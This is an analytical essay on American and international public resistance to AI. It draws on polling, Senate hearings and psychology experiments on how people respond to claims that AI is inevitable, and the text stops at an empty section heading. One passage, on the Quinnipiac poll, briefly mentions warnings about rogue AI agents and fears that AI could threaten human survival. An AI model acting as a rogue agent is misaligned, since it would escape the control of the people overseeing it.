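# Public resistance to AI deployment: how people respond to claims of inevitability, one-sided benefits and dismissed concerns

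## The three ways of arguing, and what counts as failure

Public resistance to AI deployment is opposition, in words or actions, from citizens, workers and elected officials as companies and governments bring AI into jobs, schools, public services and everyday products. It ranges from an unfavourable answer in a poll to a refusal at work or a street protest. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five US surveys with differently phrased questions about AI and found that more people were negative than positive in every one.

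People who want AI adopted, including executives, investors and some officials, tend to argue in three ways. They say that AI is coming whatever anyone does. They emphasize its benefits and say little about its risks. And they attribute objections to ignorance or fear, especially those unrelated to whether the technology works. The polls alone cannot establish that these arguments fail. Psychologists describe two opposite responses to losing a choice. Reactance is the urge to defend a freedom that feels threatened, and rationalization is coming to see a situation more favourably because it seems inescapable. People who hear that AI is unstoppable might respond in either way.

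### The three moves

An inevitability claim is a statement that AI adoption will happen whatever the audience thinks or does, offered as a reason to accept it. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, made one before a US Senate subcommittee on 12 September 2023, saying that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle." Dally's reasons, also in the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), were that the algorithms were public, anyone could send the software across the world in a moment, and no country or company controlled a chokepoint. Dally then drew a policy conclusion, which turned the prediction into an inevitability claim. In remarks reported in PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI*, Dally said that models are so portable that they fit on a USB drive, and that what government could regulate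 was their deployment and use.

Stressing benefits over risks produces a one-sided message, which gives only the arguments for its conclusion. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023 is one of the purest examples. Andreessen argues that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology has caused. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares the manifesto with texts from two groups that criticize AI for quite different reasons.

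Not every promoter of AI talks like this. The heads of the leading AI companies often warn of catastrophe, though this has not obviously helped them. According to Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026), critics see such warnings as hypocrisy or fear-based marketing when they come from companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed AI up. So we have to judge whether each message is one-sided by what it says rather than by who employs the speaker.

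The third way of arguing is to dismiss non-technical concerns, which are objections about work, fairness, power, meaning, consent or morality rather than about whether the system works. Oldenburg and Papyshev found that Andreessen's manifesto casts worries about inequality and ethics as ideological or irrational, and its critics as "Luddites" or "communists". A milder and more common version blames the objection on somebody else's influence. *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the backlash "extremely hurtful" and blamed "doomers" for spreading a negative narrative. The article also quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, on the world's "many cynics". That example fits less well, because Suleyman was complaining about people who find AI "underwhelming", which is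 an objection to its performance.

People who dismiss concerns about a technology often rely on what scholars call the deficit model, which holds that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge and will accept it once informed. A concern about who gains and who loses fits that theory poorly. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) that many Americans doubt they will be among the winners, based on the past twenty years of technology. They may be wrong, but they are reasoning from evidence, and a better explanation of how AI works would not address their concern.

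### Technological determinism and the "Borg Complex"

Inevitability claims draw on an older idea, technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. If that were true, whether people wanted a technology would make no difference to whether it arrived. Historians of technology mostly resist this view. Thomas Misa, for example, points out that alternatives that lost out tend to drop from the record, so the surviving path looks like the only one that was possible. The political theorist Langdon Winner held a position in between. He argued that people have the most freedom when a technology first appears, and lose it as equipment, investment and habit become fixed around the early choices. An inevitability claim can therefore be false when someone first makes it and close to true twenty years later, partly because people believed it.

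L. M. Sacasas, who writes on technology and culture, began collecting examples of these arguments well before the present wave of AI. The Frailest Thing's *The Borg Complex Case Files* (2013) describes how Sacasas coined the term "Borg Complex" in June 2012, in response to an article announcing that religion would have to adapt to technology. The name comes from the aliens in *Star Trek* who tell their victims that resistance is futile. The Frailest Thing's *Borg Complex* (2013) lists eight symptoms, seven of which fall under the three moves. Making grandiose, unsupported claims for a technology is a case of one-sided benefits. Announcing that everyone will have to adapt and predicting a bleak future for those who refuse are both inevitability claims. Four more symptoms dismiss objectors: using "Luddite" as a slur, giving lip service to a concern before waving it away, treating caution as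 nostalgia, and citing history only to make present worries look silly. The eighth, contempt for past cultural achievements, is rarer in arguments about AI.

Some of the predictions in the catalogue were wrong. The technology executive Phil Libin predicted that in as little as three years, glasses without digital information in them would seem "barbaric", but digital glasses were still a curiosity when the three years ended in 2016. Sacasas's argument does not depend on the forecasts being wrong, though. The term describes a stance and how people use it, and Sacasas allows that a claim made in that spirit may come true. Sacasas picked the examples because they fitted the term, so the catalogue cannot show how common the rhetoric is. It also contains no evidence of how listeners responded.

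People who don't promote AI can be determinists too. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite an earlier study of policy papers from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. They also find determinism among writers who expect AI to wipe out humanity, and a related fatalism among some scholars of AI's present harms, who think those harms are too deeply rooted for regulation to address.

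### The argument before the US Senate

The best-documented case of a receptive audience for the inevitability claim is in Congress. A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. For *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) reviewed the fifteen hours of recordings and transcripts and sorted passages of a few lines each into recurring themes. Industry witnesses repeatedly expressed three ideas that also appeared in the senators' own remarks: AI has tremendous potential benefits, AI is inevitable, and American companies building AI serve the country's values and its contest with China. Leach calls the third idea AI nationalism.

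On inevitability, Leach pairs Dally's genie with Senator Cory Booker's statement that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did not say outright that AI was inevitable, but Leach finds the claim implied in the choice he offered the senators between releasing AI gradually so that institutions could adjust and building a very powerful system in secret, then releasing it all at once. Altman did not include the option of not building it. Some experts had called for a pause in AI development, and two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified before Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee. Blumenthal replied, "I don't think it's going to happen", because the field had become a gold rush.

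Claims about AI's benefits also spread, but without their original qualifications. Altman told the senators that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not do so. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

This is evidence that the argument can persuade legislators, though it supports a narrower conclusion than Leach draws. Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and counts ten of sixteen, but the paper's appendix lists 21 names and classes eight of them solely as industry. Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have picked up the image from Dally. Both may have drawn on phrases already in use in Washington. A study of transcripts can show that witnesses and senators reasoned alike, but it cannot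 show who persuaded whom.

Leach takes Blumenthal to have given up on legislation that would slow AI or meaningfully shape it. That is right about slowing AI but not about shaping it. At the July 2023 hearing, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal called AI "an inexorable flow of development" and in the same speech asked for a licensing regime, outside audits and "enforceable laws". A statement in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, gives the same reasoning in brief: AI is here, so beware of what it will do if uncontrolled. In September Blumenthal applied the language of inevitability to regulating the industry: "make no mistake, there will be regulation." Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, accepted that AI would bring benefits but asked who would get them. He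 was sure the companies would and much less sure the American people would. At the last hearing, in September 2024, Blumenthal understood two witnesses to be assuring him that "the horse was not out of the barn", according to Tech Policy Press' *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*. The inevitability claim had removed a pause from serious discussion, but these senators were still unwilling to leave AI alone.

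Even slowing development has since become an option again. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a detailed plan for slowing it, and Altman voiced support for pacing it (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Other executives objected, and a plan does not mean a slowdown will happen. But the industry can hardly tell Congress that slowing is impossible when some of its leaders are calling for a coordinated slowdown. Lawmakers are also losing patience with the industry. In *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), members of both parties complained that executives alternate between promising prosperity and doom, sometimes in the same appearance.

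Some legislators still make the inevitability claim unprompted. Nat Kendall-Taylor runs the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how the public understands social issues. In *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, Kendall-Taylor (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen comparing the Senate to a glacier and AI's risks to a rushing stream. Kendall-Taylor argues that supporters of regulation who talk this way weaken the demand for it, but gives no figures for that effect. If Kendall-Taylor is right, the claim may leave even people who dislike AI resigned to it, and a company that wants to avoid regulation would not count that as a failure.

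### The forecast and the use people make of it

The argument that people should not object to AI because it will spread assumes that objecting to something unstoppable is pointless. This assumption is weak because people object to get better terms, to keep a technology out of a particular school or workplace, or to settle who pays for the damage, and none of this requires stopping AI altogether. In an email to Axios for *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), Avriel Epps of the University of California, Riverside, wrote that the underlying technology is here to stay, but that its being "embedded in every aspect of our lives" is not inevitable.

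An audience can therefore accept the forecast and stay unpersuaded. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a loosely similar result from a survey of more than 7,300 American adults. Respondents expected AI to make the economy grow, did not expect it to bring jobs, and were negative about it overall. Expecting growth is different from thinking AI is unstoppable, but these respondents already believed a good part of what AI's promoters tell them.

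The forecast also comes with a threat. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*, from April 2026, summarized the leading companies' message, in the reporter's own words, as "Get on the AI train or get left behind." The same article mentions a 20-year-old student at the University of North Carolina who felt she had to learn to use AI to compete for jobs, even if it conflicted with her ethics. The message worked on her in the sense that she will use the product, but it did not win her approval.

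In May 2026, Axios reported that the leaders of several top AI companies were surprised by negative public opinion because they saw AI as just as inevitable as the rise of the internet. Asked about the poor polling, Rahul Vohra, who heads an AI email company, said, "We don't really see that." People who think AI's inevitability settles the matter may see opponents as simply slow to accept it.

Another difficulty is that people can make the forecast come true by acting on it. Sacasas returned to the subject in The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* after Ohio State University mandated the use of AI and Purdue University made competence in it a graduation requirement. Sacasas asks, in effect, why universities would compel students to adopt AI if they were bound to adopt it anyway. One answer is that a university may require a skill because it expects the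 skill to matter, as universities do with writing. The point about responsibility is harder to answer. Sacasas quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who half a century ago called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". The myth lets people who are making decisions feel that nobody is making them.

### Four outcomes

Whether these arguments fail depends on what they were supposed to achieve, and four outcomes are easy to confuse.

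Attitude is what people think of AI, and use is whether they take it up. The two can move in opposite directions. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) reports a 2026 Pew Research Center poll in which Americans held a strongly negative view of AI while using it more than ever. Trust in the speaker is separate from both. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a poll that asked adults under 35 whether they trusted nine technology executives to act responsibly on AI. The most trusted, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, was trusted by 35%. A listener might distrust Nadella's industry and still use Microsoft's software every day. Action covers votes, protests, lawsuits, strikes and quiet refusal at work. *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a G20 gathering in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September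 2026, where technology executives praised AI inside while hundreds of people protested outside against data centres, among other things.

The outcome that matters depends on who is making the argument. A software company can tolerate customers who complain but keep paying, while a company that needs a town's permission to build a data centre has to take a few hundred determined opponents seriously, however many residents use chatbots. It also matters whether an argument merely fails to change people's views or turns them further against AI than saying nothing would have. Critics of the industry often claim that its arguments turn people against AI when they have evidence only that the arguments fail to persuade.

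The evidence comes in four kinds. Surveys show how many people hold a view and whether that number is changing, but not which argument, if any, produced the view. Roser's comparison suggests that the direction of the answers is more trustworthy than any single percentage. Framing experiments randomly assign people to read different presentations of a subject, so they can show that a presentation caused a difference in people's answers, though the difference is usually small and measured minutes later. Pollsters and campaigns run message tests to find the arguments an audience thinks convincing, but these may not be the arguments that change people's minds. Case histories show what people did when something was at stake, but many causes were at work together.

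## What opinion surveys show

American opinion of AI worsened sharply once, between December 2022 and August 2023, and by the longest-running measure it has barely changed since. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organization, produces that measure by asking whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The table combines the results of each wave with the age groups in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

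| Survey | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) | More concerned, ages 18–29 (%) | More concerned, ages 50–64 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 |

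Of the 15-point rise from 37% to 52%, 14 points came in the eight months or so after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. People usually quote only the endpoints, which makes the rise look steady. The 2021 question was worded differently, since it first described AI as programs that learn tasks humans typically do. But the December 2022 question used the present wording and got almost the same answer, so the change probably made little difference.

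Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but between 2023 and 2026 it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The rise among younger adults has received most of the attention. Figures for a single age group are less precise than the total, but concern among the older group fell in three surveys in a row, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the decline.

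Gallup, working with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share answering "more harm" was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Gallup describes this as a cooling after two years of improvement, though it could equally be called a return to the 2023 level. Adults under 30 are again the exception, with the share choosing "more harm" rising from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

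Gallup's results also provide weak evidence against the deficit model, which predicts that negative views will decline as people learn more about AI. The share of adults who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% in two years, and familiarity and negative views both grew in every age group. The evidence is weak because people's ratings of their own knowledge are a poor measure of what they actually know.

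Much of the difference between polls comes from the answer options they give. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good. Gallup's figures are 39% and 9%, mainly because 52% of its respondents chose a middle option, which Quinnipiac does not report. A writer can therefore quote Quinnipiac to show a majority against AI or Gallup to show an ambivalent public without misreporting either poll.

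### Slower, or stopped

Questions about pace get the most lopsided answers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago. The poll ran from 24 to 28 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 2.9 points. Of those polled, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was right. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from seven months earlier, when 63% of 5,119 adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly.

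People who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily want it to end. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from 18 September, reported as its main finding that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac offered four positions on what AI companies should do, and 47% chose slowing down, while 30% chose a conditional halt, in which companies would stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Support for stopping goes up when a pollster offers a cruder choice. In a November survey by the firm Blue Rose Research, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

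When a poll offers a middle option, most people seem to want AI on better terms rather than no AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Telling people that AI is inevitable does not address that demand.

### Rejecting the promised benefit

In its November survey, Blue Rose also asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies present as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 65% rejected a world without work, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure. In the same survey, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively, and 59% did not want to live in a world run by superintelligent AI.

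Teslo points out that these respondents were rejecting AI that works as its makers hope. If that is right, it is a serious problem for one-sided messages. An executive who promises an end to work assumes that the audience wants one. A more vivid description of that benefit would make it sound worse to listeners who do not want it, and adding a frank account of the risks would not help.

The meaning of the 65% depends on what respondents pictured. Teslo summarizes the item as "the idea of a world without work", which leaves open whether anyone would still have an income, so some respondents may have been rejecting poverty. An earlier Blue Rose poll asked 12,000 Americans about a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti mainly concluded that people want the gains shared broadly and equally, which suggests that some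 opponents would accept such a world on those terms. But Americans also feared that AI would hollow out the meaning of work and threaten people's sense of well-being, according to *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. Money would not resolve that worry. Both motives probably contribute to the 65%, but the figure doesn't show how much each matters.

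The pollster is also partisan. Teslo credits the November survey to Blue Rose itself, and ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) had called the firm's March survey on AI and the cost of living a Democratic Party messaging document, citing a last slide about which rhetoric "increases support for Democrats". ITIF, a think tank, tends to favour rapid adoption of technology, and its complaint concerns a different questionnaire, but the exact percentages still deserve some caution. Their general direction is more reliable, because nonpartisan pollsters find similar results. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

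CBS News found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI and concerned about jobs in the same poll. "Benefits" is therefore too broad a category for judging whether positive messages work, since the same person may welcome a promise of scientific discovery and reject a promise of life without employment. Anyone trying to persuade the 65% has to deal with the preferences they have now, although some of them might come to enjoy a world without work, because people are poor at predicting how they would feel in circumstances nobody has lived through.

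### Using what one dislikes

Use grew quickly while opinion stagnated. Pew found in 2024 that 33% of American adults had used an AI chatbot. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues, also at Pew, found that 49% used one and 24% did so every day. Pew asked in 2024 whether people had "ever used" a chatbot and in 2026 whether they "ever use" one, which is if anything a stricter test. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a similar rise in the share of adults who had used a major AI tool, from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in its latest survey.

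Commentators often say that use is rising while opinion worsens, which fits young adults very well but is slightly off for adults as a whole, because Pew's measure of concern was flat over those two years. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), and adults under 30 are the most likely of any age group to expect AI to harm society (48%).

A promoter of AI could build a strong argument on these numbers. Answering a poll takes almost no effort, whereas using a product takes time and sometimes money, so behaviour is the better guide to what people value. Users mostly say that the product helps them. Thirty per cent of all adults, or about six in ten chatbot users, told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Americans have complained about social media for years and kept using it. AI can also spread without each person's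 approval, because an employer can build it into the payroll system and a search company can put it at the top of the results page. People who wish AI did not exist still have a reason to adopt it, because they are at a disadvantage if their competitors use it and they don't. Once a generation has started work with these tools, objections to them lose most of their practical effect. If all this is right, companies can outlast the public's discontent, and their spokespeople's arguments hardly matter.

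This argument is hard to fault as a sales forecast, but it undermines the claim that people have consented, because several of its steps describe people adopting AI without wanting to. A person's use of a tool is evidence that it is worth having for them, given its price and what everybody else is doing, but not that they would have chosen for everybody to have it. The Pew respondents seem to draw this distinction. Over the next twenty years, 40% expected AI to be bad for society and 16% expected it to be good, while 31% expected it to be bad for their own lives and 23% expected it to be good. Someone can consistently find a chatbot useful and fear what happens when every student and employer has one.

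Some AI use involves very little choice. Sixty per cent of adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which appear whether or not people ask for them. That is more than the share who use chatbots, and another 10% were not sure whether they read the summaries.

Using AI is different from being subject to its decisions. The Rutgers researchers found that Americans are far less comfortable when AI makes decisions about them, and still prefer humans to make the consequential ones. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not agreed to let software judge a loan application. Someone who relies on a chatbot every day can hardly call it useless, but can easily still have non-technical concerns about it. Pew found that adults under 30, most of whom use chatbots, are as likely to say these tools hurt their creativity as to say they help it.

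### Where opinion is better, and where it fell

Concern about AI is higher in the United States than in most other countries surveyed. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that across 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were mainly concerned about AI's growing use in daily life and 16% were mainly excited. In the United States, 50% were mainly concerned, a level matched only by Italy, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The figure was 16% in South Korea and 19% in India.

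The polling company Ipsos surveys people in 32 countries every year. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that nearly equal shares of people are excited and nervous about products that use AI, and many are both. People in Asia and Latin America are more likely to think that AI's benefits exceed its drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to be nervous. Britain is one of the more pessimistic countries. In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62% of Britons were nervous, compared with an average of 50%, and 29% were excited.

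Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation from Stanford University, uses earlier Ipsos data from 30 countries to show that in many of them people became more likely between 2022 and 2025 to say that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The report's summary (Stanford HAI, 2026) shows that more than 80% of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and that Southeast Asia is also among the most optimistic regions. Expecting AI to transform life evidently does not make people resent it, and may even go with liking it. But a fast-growing economy could encourage both views, and online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are more urban and better educated than average.

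Sponsorship and wording complicate these comparisons too. Ipsos (2026) carried out a separate survey in 21 countries for Google, which sells AI. Respondents were excited about many uses of AI and preferred advancing it to protecting the industries it affects. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans wanted their government to protect workers. The surveys covered different populations, but the wording must account for part of the gap, since "impacted industries" attract less sympathy than workers do.

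The most detailed record of falling acceptance comes from Switzerland. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares a survey of 1,514 people in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT's release, with a repeat survey of 1,488 people in July and August 2023. The two samples were separate and weighted to represent the Swiss population, so the study tracks changes in national opinion rather than in individuals' views. Respondents considered seven decisions: detecting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, making a medical diagnosis, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. For each, they rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make the decision, then chose the best way to make it on a scale from AI alone to humans alone.

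Averaged over the seven decisions, "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30% of answers, and "definitely acceptable" fell from 13% to 10%. The share of answers that excluded AI altogether rose from 18% to 26%. Most answers in both waves were for some combination of human and machine, though the share fell from 72% to 67%. Acceptance stayed fairly stable among people with university degrees, while less educated people became more critical. Acceptance fell significantly among women in five of the seven scenarios and among men in one.

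None of the seven decisions involves a chatbot, yet the arrival of chatbots seems to have made people less willing to let quite different software assess a loan. Baumann and colleagues suggest that news coverage played a large part, since the share of Swiss news articles mentioning AI tripled and many reported errors and bias. They also suggest that the public's idea of what "AI" means may have changed. To keep the meaning steady, they told respondents to think of systems in use today and ignore the superhuman machines of science fiction, but they cannot be sure that people complied. They acknowledge that their design does not identify a cause.

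### What else could have caused the decline

The Swiss fall, Pew's jump and a sudden shift that Ipsos found between its 2022 and 2023 surveys all coincide. When separate pollsters using different questions find a shift at the same time in several countries, the most likely cause is something that happened everywhere, and ChatGPT's release is the obvious candidate. Executives' statements about AI were part of the news that followed and may have contributed, but the timing makes their way of arguing an unlikely main cause. Five weeks after Pew finished the survey that recorded the jump, the Nvidia scientist William Dally told the Senate that the genie was out of the bottle. Pew's total was the same after three more years of promotion.

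These results are reasonable evidence that promotion has failed to win Americans over, but they don't show that it turned Americans against AI, because none of them separates people who had heard the claim that AI is inevitable from people who had not. The international figures make it even harder to argue that promotion had this effect, because many of the same companies promote the same products in countries where opinion improved.

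Fear for jobs is probably the best rival explanation for why young people have recently soured on AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who told Pew that AI would reduce the number of American jobs rose from 61% to 73%. In Gallup's survey, it rose from 62% to 75% in a single year. The fear is mostly about the future. A sociologist who commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026 wrote in Fortune (2026) that there was still little solid data on whether AI tools eliminate or create jobs.

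The explanation overlaps with messaging, however, because some of the most alarming forecasts come from the industry. Teslo describes an interview in which Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, calmly explained that nearly every human would become permanently unemployable. If statements like that frighten people, the industry did some damage by being candid about job losses, not by keeping silent about them. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose chief concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He fully accepts the claim that AI is inevitable but takes no comfort in it: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. "It's going to evolve."

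Incidents are another possible explanation for negative views of AI, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect. The Quinnipiac poll of September 2026 followed warnings about rogue AI agents, and 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Yet the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life had hardly changed since March. Either the warnings affected other fears, or the people who took them seriously already had negative views of AI.

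Party politics strongly affects some answers. In 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By 2026, under a Republican president, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. The share with little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly was 59% in both years, but Democrats had become more doubtful and Republicans less. Supporters of both parties heard the same executives, so the executives' statements alone cannot explain these opposite shifts.

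Democrats and Republicans may also be starting to divide over the pace of AI. In a poll that YouGov (2026) ran for *The Economist* at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll four months later, the figures were 76% and 54%. Part of the wider gap may be due to the pollsters' different methods, but President Trump had also come out against slowing AI down by the time of the second poll.

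Distrust of companies could just as easily be a cause of failed messages as a result of them, because people who already distrust a speaker will discount good arguments as well as bad ones. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Trust was also low in earlier years. Gallup found that 27% of adults trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% the year before but still somewhat above the 2023 level. Among adults under 30, the share with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29% to 41% in one year, the same year in which their view of AI itself fell furthest. Distrust may have worsened their view of AI, or fear about jobs may have worsened both their trust in businesses and their view of AI.

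*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI, published between 2011 and 2025. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, and only 12.4% on survey experiments. More polling of the same kind is unlikely to settle how people respond to claims of inevitability, one-sided benefits and dismissed concerns.

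## Experiments on unavoidable change

Unlike pollsters, experimenters can isolate the effect of a claim by deciding who reads it. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people respond to losing a choice, mostly using speed limits, tuition fees and elections rather than AI. They have arrived at two established theories, reactance and rationalization, that contradict each other. Telling people that AI is unstoppable should make them like it less if they respond with reactance, and more if they respond with rationalization.

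### How reactance works

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into four steps. First, a person has a freedom, meaning something they know they can do and feel able to do. Second, something removes that freedom, as a ban does, or threatens it, as pressure to change the person's mind does. Brehm counted both. Third, the person becomes motivated to get the freedom back. Fourth, they try to do so, either directly, by doing the forbidden thing, or by encouraging others to do it or turning on whoever made the threat. The lost option also starts to look better. Brehm and three colleagues found in 1966 that people rated a record more highly after learning that they could not choose it as a gift.

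Because of the first step, the theory predicts that people will show reactance more often when told "you will have to use AI to keep your job" than when told "AI will transform the economy." Only the claim about their job takes away a specific freedom, that of working without AI.

Rosenberg and colleagues add that reactance gets stronger when the threat is more severe and when the speaker is more obviously trying to persuade. When people try to restore a freedom and fail, they may stop feeling reactance and feel defeated instead. People who feel defeated have given up fighting without coming to like the situation, so a lack of protest does not mean that people approve.

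Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, and early researchers inferred it from what people did. Researchers now usually measure it as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts about the message. According to *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, Stephen Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies supported that approach.

A newer meta-analysis, *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), covers 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. Language that threatens people's freedom ("you must") raised reactance compared with milder language ("perhaps you could"), with a correlation of .20. At that size, about 58% of those who read the forceful version would be above the median for reactance, against 42% of those who read the mild one. Forceful wording had a correlation of .21 with anger, and anger had a correlation of −.23 with persuasion. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate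 of how much forceful wording reduces persuasion by making people angry. The result is a correlation of about −.05, which is tiny. Even that may be too high, because people who disagreed from the start were probably both angrier and harder to persuade.

A message can also annoy some people and still persuade people on average. Rode et al. (2022) pooled 20 experiments, with 19,200 participants, on telling people that scientists agree about climate change. On average, the message moved attitudes slightly towards the scientists' view, by 0.09 standard deviations. Political affiliation made no significant difference, though one might expect American conservatives to resent the message, and Rode et al. found little evidence that it backfired. Telling people what scientists think is gentler than telling them that they have no choice, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a pushy message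 about AI will turn its audience against AI.

### The opposite prediction

People also come to accept what they expect to happen. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) tested this in the week before the US presidential election of November 2000. Researchers approached 288 people at Stanford University, San Francisco airport and a shopping mall in Palo Alto. Each person read a forecast attributed to experts who had predicted the last four elections to within one percentage point. The five versions ranged from a 51%–43% win for Al Gore to a 51%–43% win for George W. Bush. Participants then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be.

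Supporters of both parties tended to like a candidate more when they read that he was likely to win. Republicans liked Gore more as his victory seemed more likely, and liked Bush less as his seemed less likely. Democrats also liked Gore less as his chances fell, but the increase in their liking for Bush as his chances rose was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The views of independents and undecided voters did not shift. Kay and colleagues think this is because people only need to reconcile themselves to outcomes they care about.

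The forecasts in this study also showed which candidate was more popular, so people may have been siding with the majority. To rule this out, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees put the chance of a change in tuition fees at 20%, 50% or 80%. The change was a very large or small increase or decrease. Students rated a very large increase as less bad when it was more likely, and a very large decrease as less attractive when it was less likely. The likelihood of a small change made no difference. Reactance theory would predict the opposite for the decrease, since a benefit should look more desirable as it becomes less likely.

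The forecasts affected students without fully convincing them. Kay and colleagues asked a separate group of 183 students, who read the same messages, how likely the change was. On a nine-point scale, the average was 4.3 among those who read that the likelihood was 20% and 6.0 among those who read that it was 80%. If that difference in belief is enough to change how people feel about a fee increase, an AI company might gain something from claiming inevitability even if its audience only half believes it.

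### Certain or merely likely

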